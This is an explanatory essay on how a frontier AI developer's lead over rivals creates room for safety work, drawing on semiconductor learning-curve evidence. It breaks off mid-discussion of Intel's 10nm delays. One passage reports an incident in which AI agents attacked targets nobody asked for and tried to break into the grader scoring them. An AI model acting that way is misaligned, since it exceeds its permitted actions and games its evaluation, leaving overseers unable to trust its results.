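# How the Size of a Frontier AI Lead Affects the Room for Safety Investment

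## What a lead is and how it could make room for safety

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. These companies also work to make their models safer by testing for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse and studying how the models fail. This work takes money and time, and a company with rivals close behind may feel it can spare little of either. A larger lead could ease that pressure, but how much safety work benefits depends on how fast rivals can catch up and whether the leading company uses its lead for safety at all.

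Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. Its safety staff want three more months, because the safeguards against use in cyberattacks are weak and nobody can yet explain some of what the model did in testing. The nearest follower (any developer behind the leader) is about six months back. The leader can release now and sell a model it does not fully trust, or it can wait, losing three months of sales and letting the follower get closer.

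Anthropic faced a choice of this kind in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted, the company said it did not plan a general release and first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Some experts thought other developers would need roughly six months to match the model, according to Tech Brew's *mythos continues to mystify* (2026). Anthropic released a public version with safeguards, Fable 5, less than three months after the first announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If the six-month estimate was right, the company used less than half the time it had. The estimate was informal, though, and "six months" can mean several different things.

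### Gap, lag and catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates three measures of a lead. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower on a given date, measured on some scale. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today.

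An invented timeline shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a leader stands at 152 on a capability index and gains 2 points a month, while a follower stands at 140, where the leader was six months ago. The follower has been keeping pace, but mostly by learning from the leader. Its own research adds about 0.4 points a month. The rest of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, outputs or people. This diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. Now suppose the leader halts.

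| Months after the halt | Leader | Follower | Gap (points) | Lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 140.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| 3 | 152 | 144.9 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 152 | 148.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 6 |
| 9 | 152 | 150.5 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 3 |
| 12 | 152 | 152.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up, because it has less and less to learn from a leader that stands still. Gan's main example has the same lag and catch-up time. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would close the same 12-point gap in six months. So followers with the same gap and lag can need very different amounts of time to catch up, depending on where their progress comes from.

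During the halt, the lag column rises for most of the year, because the leader had long since passed each level the follower reaches. It drops to zero only when the follower catches up. Someone who tracked only the lag would therefore think the leader's position was becoming more secure even as the follower approached.

Most published measurements are nevertheless lags, because anyone can compute a lag from past test scores. Estimating catch-up time requires forecasting what the follower would do without an advancing leader to learn from. The gap is easy to state, but its meaning depends on the scale and on the speed of progress. A 12-point gap is six months of work at 2 points a month and three months at 4.

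### How much of the lead is usable

A leader cannot spend all of its catch-up time on safety. If it waits until the follower draws level, it has no lead left, and it still has to move staff and computing power back to capability research before it can advance again. In the basic account, usable time is therefore catch-up time minus the time needed to restart and any margin the leader wants to keep.

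The leader in the timeline could stop for six months if the follower needs twelve months to catch up, restarting takes two, and the leader keeps a margin of four. That is more than enough for three months of safety work. The follower that relies on its own research needs only six months to catch up, so with the same restart time and margin, the leader couldn't stop at all. The margin is partly to allow for error, because the leader has to estimate the follower's position from outside and the follower may have a better model than it has shown.

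*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies this reasoning to countries. The group estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It thinks that year would be enough to cut the risk substantially if the United States used it wisely. Both figures are the group's own judgments, and Gan took the six and twelve months from them, so the two sources are not independent evidence. The section on how long a leader can pause covers how catch-up time depends on diffusion and the follower's own research.

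### Safety work that takes resources and safety work that takes time

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that responsible development takes both money and time. A company pays for testing, data curation and research into social effects. It also loses time when it could have used those resources to build a less constrained system sooner. The expense and the delay draw on a lead in different ways.

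The difference is clearest with computing power, which a developer in Gan's model divides among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety. If the leader raises the safety share to 25% by taking computing power only from customers, it loses revenue but keeps up its capability research and its lead. In Gan's simulation, catch-up time then never falls below 9.9 months, the same minimum as in an all-out race. If the leader takes the increase from capability research instead, its models improve more slowly and the follower gains on it. AI Futures Project proposes a rule that would reserve at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

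Some safety work does not go faster with more chips, so a rich company may not be able to buy all the safety it needs out of revenue without slowing down. People have to notice a strange behaviour, form an idea about it, run a test and think again. Gan models this by assuming that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns, so that four times the safety share makes learning only one and a half times as fast. The true figures could make money a better or a worse substitute for time than Gan assumes.

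Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came to a similar view from experience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. He and others call this pacing, which by his account does not mean halting training. He also thinks that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world and people could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. On that view, a month of delay is more useful once the leader has a model that shows the problems it needs to solve.

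### Delaying a release and delaying training

The developer with the finished model can hold back its release and keep training the next model, or it can stop training as well.

A release delay keeps the model away from people who would misuse it, but does much less to reduce dangers inside the company, where staff may already be using the model to build its successor. Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the grader scoring their work. Delaying release does not protect against such a failure during a developer's own tests.

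Gan's model distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from keeping a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable successor, which may behave in ways nobody foresaw. Stopping training removes the step hazard for as long as the stop lasts. The state hazard of the existing model continues, but it falls as safety knowledge grows.

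The kind of delay also changes how long the follower takes. If the leader in the timeline keeps training at its old speed, and the follower keeps learning from it as before, the follower reaches 152 points after six months instead of twelve. The leader is still ahead at 164, but the follower now has the ability the leader was holding back. Keeping the new models secret would slow the follower somewhat. AI Futures Project makes the related point that a slowdown in the United States would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to distill from (that is, to use as a source of training data for their own).

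Staff at the leading companies are debating both kinds of delay. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary of that report in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the options under debate range from keeping future frontier models for internal use only to not training new ones at all.

### What a close follower can do

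A follower can take the leader's customers. Many of the relevant followers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two of these models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualized revenue. They describe the fear that models nearly as good, at a fraction of the cost, would ruin the leaders' profit margins. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, regardless of those models' market share. Lower margins leave less money for safety work and make it harder for the leaders to delay new products.

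The size of this loss is uncertain. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, but they concede that latecomers sometimes do better because they can build on the front-runner's research and know more about the market. In those cases, a leader gives up less by waiting. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is a company's account of its own conduct, but it amounts to a claim that a leader can make such sacrifices and stay in front.

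A follower can also release the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards. The leader may spend three months teaching its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, but that work doesn't protect anyone from an equally capable model that complies. Open weights make the problem worse, because a user who can modify a model can also train it to stop refusing. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM 5.3 has already used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

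The leader's caution may still have helped. While Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, it gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. Willison thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off because it gave trusted teams a head start on the risks. Anything defenders fix before the follower catches up stays fixed. But withholding the model stops providing protection once an equally capable one is available without safeguards, no matter how far ahead the leader is by then.

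### Which follower counts

A leader has several followers, each with its own lag. Rival companies can be very close. When Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October 2026, Patience placed it at the frontier alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would put four companies within a short distance of one another. For a foreign programme, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) cites a US Commerce Department analysis that placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. Lags also differ among open-weight developers. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on the same date. The categories overlap, since Kimi is both Chinese and open-weight, and the figures come from different tests and months.

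Which follower limits a leader therefore depends on what the leader fears. A company worried about losing customers has to watch its closest commercial rival, against which it may have no usable time. A leader worried about cyberattacks by criminals has until someone releases an open-weight model with the same hacking skill, and the lag in general ability is only a rough guide to when that will happen. A government concerned about military advantage will look at the foreign programme, including what it has not made public.

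### Why chipmaking serves as evidence

Frontier AI has existed for only a few years, which is too short to show how leads usually end. Chipmaking has a decades-long record of how long technical leads lasted and what eroded them. Firms raced through successive product generations, economists could track prices and output, and several governments spent heavily to help their own companies catch up. The record is much weaker evidence on safety, because chipmakers used their leads mainly to earn profits and fund the next generation. Copying is also harder in chipmaking, where a follower has to build a factory and master hundreds of production steps, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model on the day it is released.

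A few terms recur in this evidence. DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the working memory of computers and phones. It is a standardized product, which makes rival firms easy to compare. A generation is one step in the industry's progress to smaller and denser circuits; makers of processors usually call it a node. A fab is a chip factory, and a modern one costs billions of dollars. Yield is the share of a fab's chips that work. It is usually low when a fab starts on a new generation and rises as engineers find the causes of defects, so a firm that starts a year earlier has had an extra year to find them.

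## How learning curves give chipmakers a lead

Baldwin and Krugman explained in *Market Access and International Competition* (1986) that when a firm starts making a new generation of chips, often 95% of the first ones fail, because temperature, timing, chemistry, vibration and dust must all be right. A wafer, the slice of silicon on which a fab makes many chips at once, costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so each working chip gets cheaper as yield rises. Economists describe this with a learning curve, which relates a firm's unit cost to the number of units it has made so far.

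### From output to cost

The usual formula is

c(Q) = c1 × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output, c1 is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. When cumulative output doubles, unit cost drops to 2^(−b) times its old level. The learning rate, the percentage fall in cost with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

Suppose the leader has made four million chips and the follower one million. The leader is two doublings ahead, so if each doubling cuts unit cost by 20%, its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the follower's. The follower therefore pays about 56% more per chip (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

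That calculation assumes that the follower learns only from its own production. In practice, some of the leader's knowledge leaks out, which economists call a spillover. Suppose a firm learns a third as much from each chip a rival makes as from each chip of its own. The leader's experience is then equivalent to making 4 + 1/3 = 4.33 million chips, and the follower's to making 1 + 4/3 = 2.33 million. The leader has 1.86 times the follower's experience instead of four times, and 1.86^0.32 is 1.22. The follower's disadvantage falls from 56% to about 22% because it has far more of its rival's output to learn from than the leader does.

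The disadvantage also shrinks as a generation ages, even if the follower never gains any time on the leader. In the table, both firms make a million chips every four months, and the leader started twelve months earlier.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's output (millions) | Follower's output (millions) | Follower's extra cost, no spillover | Follower's extra cost, one-third spillover |
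|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 56% | 22% |
| 24 | 6 | 3 | 25% | 11% |
| 36 | 9 | 6 | 14% | 7% |

The lag is twelve months in every row, but the cost advantage it gives the leader falls by about three-quarters without spillovers and by about two-thirds with them. In practice, output grows as yields improve, so the advantage would shrink more slowly.

### How steep the curve is

The 20% rate and the one-third spillover both come from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which uses quarterly data on DRAM prices and on shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. The data cover seven generations of chips, from the 4K (about four thousand bits) to the 16M (about sixteen million). Irwin and Klenow treated a later 5-volt version of the 16K chip separately, which gave them eight sets of estimates.

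Firms do not publish what each chip costs them, so Irwin and Klenow inferred costs from prices and market shares. DRAM chips of one generation sell for nearly the same price whoever makes them. If each firm chooses its output knowing that extra chips will push the price down, a firm with a larger share earns a larger margin, so it must have lower costs. Irwin and Klenow assumed that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by 1.8%, which implies that a firm with 18% of the market has a cost equal to 90% of the price, and a firm with 9% has a cost equal to 95%. This cost is what remains after subtracting the value of what the firm learns by making the chip. They then estimated how the inferred cost changed with the firm's own past output, that of other firms in its country, and that of firms abroad.

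In Irwin and Klenow's main estimates, the learning rate ranges from 14% to 29% across the chip generations and averages 20%. The industry's rule of thumb was 28%, which they traced to a US Commerce Department study that compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975, when the technology was very young.

Cumulative output rises with time, so it is harder to tell whether costs fell because firms had made more chips or because time had passed. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average rate fell only to 18%, but the rate for the 1M chip fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for the 16M chip from 16% to 7%. Baldwin and Krugman had raised the same doubt about their own work. If costs fall with time alone, a large firm gains nothing over a small one by producing more, though they noted that people in the industry believed output was what mattered. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction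 Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of quarterly DRAM data, finds weaker learning once it accounts for firms making several products, and stronger learning early in a product's life than later. The 20% figure is a reasonable average for memory chips but does not reliably predict the rate for any one generation.

### What followers learn from leaders

Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learns roughly 0.3 times as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own. A firm therefore keeps most of the benefit of each extra chip it makes. But the rest of the world has usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so a firm learns more overall from other firms' chips than from its own.

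In the example, adding other firms that have together made 12 million chips raises the leader's experience to 8.33 and the follower's to 6.33, which cuts the follower's disadvantage from 22% to about 9%. A leader in a crowded industry has less protection than the same leader facing one rival, because the follower also learns from all the other firms.

Firms learned about as much from chips made abroad as from chips made by domestic rivals, so a government that subsidized its own firms also helped foreign firms learn. Irwin and Klenow found no general difference in learning speed between Japanese firms and others, contrary to what many Americans had feared. For six of the eight chip types, they also rejected the fear that Japanese firms learned from American firms while American firms learned nothing from them. They could not tell how the knowledge spread. It might have moved through engineers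 who changed jobs, informal exchanges or joint ventures, but their data on joint ventures were too imprecise to settle the matter.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) studies foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. It uses 17,089 survey responses on wafer orders between 2004 and 2019 and excludes memory chips. It estimates a learning rate of about 22%, close to Irwin and Klenow's average, but finds that a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from an equal amount of output in another country. In the two-firm example, replacing the one-third spillover with one-seventh raises the follower's disadvantage from 22% to about 37%.

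Goldberg and colleagues' estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on how they treat spillovers. If foundries learn only from their own output in each technology, the estimated rate is 4.5%. Allowing for learning across technologies within a foundry raises it to 12.4%, and adding spillovers between countries raises it to 22.3%. The estimates differ because of how followers price their chips. When Chinese foundries began making chips at 90 nanometres (a measure of how fine the circuits are), they charged less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had when they started, and their prices then fell slowly. If the newcomers are assumed to have started with no experience, the slow decline looks like slow learning. Goldberg and colleagues instead read the low starting price as a sign that the newcomers had already learned from those ahead of them.

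A low starting price could also come from a subsidy. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages and for subsidies that stay constant over the period, but say they cannot rule out that a government paid for the first, expensive months of production. They note that followers in several other countries also entered at lower prices than the leaders, which makes an explanation specific to China less likely. They stress that much of this learning may depend on firms choosing to share technology, so a leader that can cut off access could keep more of its advantage. But equipment makers and chip designers work with several foundries and can carry knowledge between them.

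### Learning takes engineers

These estimates relate cost to output, but Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, argue that the learning curve results from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs. Production reveals problems, but engineers have to study them and change the process. If they are right, a follower with more or better engineers could learn faster than its output alone would suggest.

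A leader can also slow its own learning. Hatch and Mowery found that introducing a new process into a factory disrupts learning on the existing ones, because scarce engineers turn to fixing the new one's problems. A firm racing to the next generation may therefore lose some of its cost advantage in the present one. Hiring would ease the shortage only if new engineers could learn the details of the process quickly.

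Many of those details are difficult to move even within one company. Some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where they developed it, so the firm loses part of that knowledge when it moves the process to a factory. Hatch and Mowery found that firms introduced new technologies more successfully when they had dedicated development facilities, placed development close to manufacturing and installed the same equipment in both. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 2001) likewise concludes that success depends on copying complex routines inside the firm. A rival without access to the factory should find those routines much harder to copy, which fits the finding that firms learn less from each other's chips than from their own.

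Baldwin and Krugman distinguished between knowing what chip to build and knowing how to build it cheaply. Followers could learn the first fairly easily. A competitor can photograph a chip to see how its circuits are laid out, and by the late 1970s everyone in the industry knew roughly how to make a 64K memory chip. But followers had to work out much of the second for themselves, because the finished chip does not show which adjustments raised the yield.

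### What carries over to the next generation

If this experience carried over, a firm that led one generation would begin the next with lower costs, and its lead could grow. Irwin and Klenow tested this by adding output of the previous generation to each firm's experience. The earlier experience made a meaningful difference in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M chips. In most of the others, a firm learned far more from its first output in the new generation than from everything it had made in the old one.

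Consistent with this result, seven firms new to DRAM entered successfully at the 64K generation, even though some people in the industry had claimed that a company had to make 16K chips to have any chance at 64K. Five existing producers left at the same generation. Since product cycles lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting a national industry might be short-lived.

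For foundries, by contrast, Goldberg and colleagues estimate that making a unit in one technology gives a foundry 18% as much experience in a second technology as making a unit in the second would. They cite TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese foundry, whose long experience with older chips has made the newest ones easier to produce. Their measure combines output from all of a foundry's other technologies, whereas Irwin and Klenow looked only at the generation immediately before, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that a leader in foundry work keeps more of its lead from one generation to the next than a leader in memory did.

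### Why leaders price low and build early

A firm that expects its costs to fall can have good reason to sell chips for less than they currently cost to make. Each chip it makes now lowers the cost of making later ones, so the chip's net cost to the firm is less than its current production cost. *The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models competition based on this effect.

Suppose a chip costs $10 to make at the start of a product cycle and $4 by the end. An extra chip made on the first day costs $10, but it also moves every later chip one place further down the curve, so the firm's total costs rise by only $4, the cost of one more chip at the end. In the simplest version of Spence's model, the firm should therefore treat $4 as its cost from the first day, and a price of $6 can make sense while each chip still costs $10. This version ignores interest and assumes that the firm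 knows how long the cycle will last and takes its rivals' output as given.

Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much foundries hold down their prices for this reason. If Taiwanese foundries had ignored the value of future learning, they would have charged about 9% more, and their profit margins would have been 8.6 percentage points higher. The figures for Japan were about 2% and 1.6 points. The large reduction in Taiwan is consistent with TSMC's position as the leader, because the first firm to use a technology must gain its experience through its own production, while followers get some of theirs from the firms ahead of them.

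Firms can also set low prices to drive rivals out or keep new ones from entering, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. Flamm (1993), in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value*, showed why this matters in trade disputes, where American authorities treated sales below an estimate of full cost as evidence of unfair pricing. A firm that meant no harm to its competitors might fail that test just because it was learning. Pozdena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found only weak evidence of anti-competitive behaviour in DRAM data.

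In Spence's simple model, if demand is steady, the firm's relevant cost stays at $4 throughout, so the price should stay flat. But Baldwin and Krugman pointed out that actual memory prices fell by around 90% in four years. The model also implies that firms build their largest factories at the start and then dismantle them as they become more efficient, which real firms don't do.

In Baldwin and Krugman's model, firms choose their capacity at the start of each chip generation and cannot get the money back. As a firm processes more batches, its yield rises and the same factories produce more working chips, which lowers the price as they reach the market. With the figures Baldwin and Krugman chose, a firm that builds twice the capacity produces about 2.6 times as many working chips, because it also learns faster. That gives every firm a reason to build a lot of capacity at the outset. Flamm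 notes that a new fab typically takes a year or more to get running, while a new generation of DRAM arrives about every three years. A firm that waits to see how well the new chip sells could therefore miss a third of the cycle.

Baldwin and Krugman's model probably overstates the advantage of size. Under ordinary competition, the model would have left room for only about two firms, yet fourteen companies made 16K chips. To reproduce the real industry, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume that firms competed much less fiercely than standard theory predicts. They acknowledged that the true advantage of size might be smaller. Spillovers as large as those Irwin and Klenow later measured would help explain how so many firms survived.

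Building early is also risky. A new fab now costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024), and the price of the chips it makes can swing sharply. Baldwin and Krugman describe memory prices falling by a factor of ten and then tripling within eighteen months in the mid-1980s. This uncertainty lowers the value of experience, because the firm may never make the later chips that experience would have made cheaper to produce. *The Learning Curve and Optimal Production Under Uncertainty* (1989) shows that such a firm should wait for a higher price before it starts producing.

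### What a delay costs

How much a chipmaker loses by waiting depends on how prices and volumes change over a chip generation. Baldwin and Krugman give both for the 16K chip. The last column is price times volume, which approximates sales for the whole industry.

| Year | Average price | Chips shipped (millions) | Sales ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $46.40 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1977 | $18.60 | 2 | 37 |
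| 1978 | $8.53 | 21 | 179 |
| 1979 | $6.03 | 70 | 422 |
| 1980 | $4.77 | 183 | 873 |
| 1981 | $2.06 | 216 | 445 |
| 1982 | $1.24 | 263 | 326 |
| 1983 | $1.05 | 239 | 251 |
| 1984 | $0.90 | 121 | 109 |

The price fell by 98% in eight years, or about 39% a year on average. Later generations followed a similar path. The price of the 64K chip fell from $150 in 1978 to $3.16 in 1984. By 1983 one 64K chip cost $3.86, less than the four 16K chips it could replace.

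Learning explains much of the price decline, but not all of it. Between the end of 1978 and the end of 1982, cumulative shipments of the 16K chip grew about 33-fold, or about five doublings. If costs fell 20% with each doubling, they would have fallen by about two-thirds in total, but the price fell by 85%. Some of the rest probably came from shrinking profit margins. Irwin and Klenow describe how the first producer of a generation has the market to itself and later faces as many as 20 competitors.

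Very few chips sold at the highest prices. If a firm with a tenth of the market had stopped selling for three months in 1977, it would have lost less than $1 million in sales. The same pause would have cost it about $22 million in 1980 and about $8 million in 1982. Its factories, already paid for, would also have stood idle.

Missing the early months still hurts a firm, because it reaches the years of heavy sales with less experience. Suppose the leader from the first table starts three months late, cutting its head start from twelve months to nine. Over the 36 months it makes 8.25 million chips instead of nine million. Without spillovers, at month 24 its unit cost is about 4% higher than it would have been, and the follower's cost disadvantage is 20% instead of 25%. The leader's extra cost keeps shrinking, to about 3% by month 36, but it never recovers the lost sales.

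A delay between making a chip and selling it is expensive too, because the price keeps falling. At the 16K chip's average rate of decline, a finished chip that reaches customers three months late sells for about 12% less. Between 1996 and 1999, Samsung introduced new scheduling methods in its fabs and cut the time to make a DRAM chip from more than 80 days to less than 30. *SLIM*, an account of the project, estimates that this brought in $1 billion in extra sales revenue, given how fast prices were falling.

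How long the damage lasts depends on the product. A memory maker that falls behind in one generation can often start the next with nearly the same useful experience as its rivals, whereas a foundry that falls behind starts the next at more of a disadvantage. In both cases, lost sales leave the firm with less to spend on the next generation. Flamm reports that semiconductor companies spent almost 15% of their sales on research and development and another 15 to 20% on plant and equipment.

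## How quickly rivals have caught up in chipmaking

A follower in chipmaking has higher costs than the leader and often less money for the next generation, yet followers have taken the lead several times. The successes below took about one to eight years, counting from when the follower seriously began to close the gap. Other followers tried and failed.

| Follower and leader | Lag at the start | Time to parity | What helped the follower | What the leader was doing |
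|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese memory makers and American ones | About one chip generation, 1976 | 3 years in development, 5 in sales | Research on production methods, steady investment, state support | Launching new generations, but investing less in downturns |
| Samsung and Japanese memory makers | About 4 years, 1983 | 8 years | Licences, imported machines, foreign expertise, investment through a slump | Still advancing, but slow to adopt larger wafers |
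| TSMC and Intel | About 2 years by Intel's schedule, 2016 | 2 years | Steady progress and Intel's delay | Struggling to raise yields |
| Samsung and SK hynix in high-bandwidth memory | 49 points of market share, mid-2025 | About 15 months, on one estimate | A newer memory process and SK hynix's delay | Waiting for customers to approve its new chip |
| Elpida and Samsung | 2 to 4 years in testing larger wafers, late 1990s | Never | A merger of Japanese memory businesses | Investing several times as much as each Japanese rival |
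| GlobalFoundries and Intel | Small, judging by its 2018 plans | Never | – | Struggling to raise yields |

These lags are measured in different ways. Some are gaps between the dates of first working chips, some are gaps between production schedules, and the one for high-bandwidth memory is a gap in sales.

### Japanese memory makers overtake American ones

Japanese companies trailed American firms through three generations of memory chips. As they closed in on the 1K chip, the Americans brought out the 4K, and when they had nearly mastered the 4K, the Americans brought out the 16K. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, dates the end of this pattern to the late 1970s, when the Japanese firms began working on the 16K and 64K chips at the same time. They had a 64K chip in 1979, nearly as soon as the Americans.

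Japanese chipmakers put more of their research into production methods than into chip design. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers. Parts from the best American firm had six times as many errors as parts from the worst Japanese one, and the Japanese chips also cost less. Japanese firms held 69.5% of the market for 64K chips in 1981, according to *Fortune* figures reproduced by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Another account from the museum puts their share of all DRAM at 80% in 1987. Most American producers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM.

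Japanese chipmakers caught up with American ones in large part by investing through bad years. From 1973 to 1978, a period that included the first oil shock, American chipmakers spent an average of 12% of their sales on plant and equipment, while Japanese chipmakers spent 17.8%. The Japanese firms belonged to large electronics groups, which could support the chip business with earnings from other products. Most of their American rivals sold mainly chips and cut back when chip sales fell. Antitrust rules kept the much larger AT&T and IBM from selling chips on the open market.

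The Americans also hesitated when the industry moved from three-inch to five-inch wafers in the late 1970s. A five-inch wafer has nearly three times the area, but it was harder to keep quality stable. Shin argues that the market leaders had more reason to be cautious, while the Japanese firms were willing to take the risk to lower their costs.

The state's contribution is harder to judge. The Japanese government protected its chipmakers with tariffs and helped fund a joint research programme, the VLSI Project, from 1976 to 1980. *The Fab visualizations* puts the budget at around 72 billion yen, of which the government provided roughly 30 billion. But only 15 to 20% of the budget went to laboratories the companies shared, according to Shin. *半導体の歴史*, a Japanese history of the industry, gives more credit to two other laboratories, each run by a separate group of companies, which carried on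 until 1986 without subsidies. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) doubt that any one policy or industrial structure explains leadership in chips. They argue that success depends on how well the existing abilities of a country's firms suit the conditions of the time.

American chipmakers later closed the quality gap. According to Time magazine, the share of American chips without errors rose from 50–60% to an average of 90% in three years, mostly because of better factories. Japanese firms had been at 85–90% at the start of that period.

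### Samsung's lag shrinks with each generation

Samsung started from further back. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, Samsung was ten years behind the American and Japanese leaders before it developed a 64K chip in 1983, and four years behind afterwards. The gap then narrowed with each generation of chips.

| Generation | Samsung's progress | Lag behind the leaders |
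|---|---|---|
| 64K | First chips in late 1983 | About 4 years |
| 256K | First chips in late 1984 | 2 to 3 years |
| 1M | Working chip in July 1986 | 1 year |
| 4M | Developed by February 1988 | 6 months |
| 16M | Mass production in 1991 | Slightly behind with a sample, first in mass production |
| 64M | Developed in the early 1990s | Ahead |

Estimates of Samsung's early lag are rough. For the 256K chip, *FAB / VOL. II* puts it at about three years, while *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), a blog post, puts it at two. Sources agree more about when Samsung caught up. The Elec, a Korean trade publication, also reports that Samsung first passed its Japanese rivals with the 16M chip and developed the 64M chip before them. According to Shin, Samsung became the largest DRAM producer in 1992.

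Licences mattered most when Samsung was starting out. According to *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (Kim, 1996), Samsung bought technology for 64K and 256K memory chips from Micron, an American memory maker, and for other memory chips from Sharp of Japan. A subsidiary in Silicon Valley developed products for the factories in Korea while Samsung had no research laboratory of its own. By the 1M generation, the company could design its own chips.

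Samsung did not also try to catch up in making chipmaking equipment. Korea imported 97% of its equipment in 1989, so its chipmakers could use the same machines as the leaders. A researcher at Hyundai's institute told Kim that Korean firms even had an advantage, because they could pick the best machine from any country while Japanese firms tended to stay with their usual domestic suppliers. *The Fab visualizations* describes how Korean firms also gained knowledge by paying retired or nearly retired Japanese engineers to fly in on Friday, advise them over the weekend and fly home on Sunday night.

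Samsung also needed enough money to survive years of losses. It entered the market in September 1984, as prices were collapsing. A 64K chip sold for about $3 in mid-1984 and $0.30 a year later. Samsung's investment in 1984 and 1985 was three times its chip sales, and by the end of 1986 it had lost about 200 billion won ($250 million). Profitable companies in the Samsung group covered the losses. Prices recovered in late 1987, after a trade agreement between the United States and Japan led Japanese firms to cut production. Within a year, Samsung had earned back everything it had invested over the previous five years. A follower with the same technology but less patient owners would probably have quit before prices recovered.

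The Korean government did little in the early years. A public research institute advised it that a semiconductor industry needed a population of more than 100 million and a large home market, neither of which Korea had. The government later paid for about half of a joint project to develop the 4M chip. Kim concludes that Samsung could have developed the chip without the project but finished sooner because of it.

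The leaders also made mistakes. By the late 1980s, chips needed more memory cells than would fit on a flat surface. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, dug the cells into the silicon, while Samsung and Hitachi stacked them on top. Toshiba and NEC then ran into falling yields and had to switch methods partway through development. Japanese firms were also shifting investment to other kinds of chips, which they expected to be more profitable, and were slower than Samsung to adopt eight-inch wafers. An eight-inch line normally cost 1.4 times as much as a six-inch line and produced 1.8 times as much. Samsung bought early and during a recession, when suppliers offered discounts, and paid only 1.2 times as much, so its output per dollar invested rose by about 50% instead of 29%.

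### TSMC passes Intel

Shin wrote in 2015 that Intel had led in microprocessors for more than four decades. Within a few years, Intel had lost its manufacturing lead to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* lists a new Intel manufacturing process every two years from 1999 to 2011. The next one, 14 nanometres, took three years and arrived in 2014. Intel planned to follow it with 10 nanometres in 2016 but repeatedly postponed volume production. In 2018 it said that it was shipping 10-nanometre chips in small numbers and that yields were improving more slowly than it had expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*.

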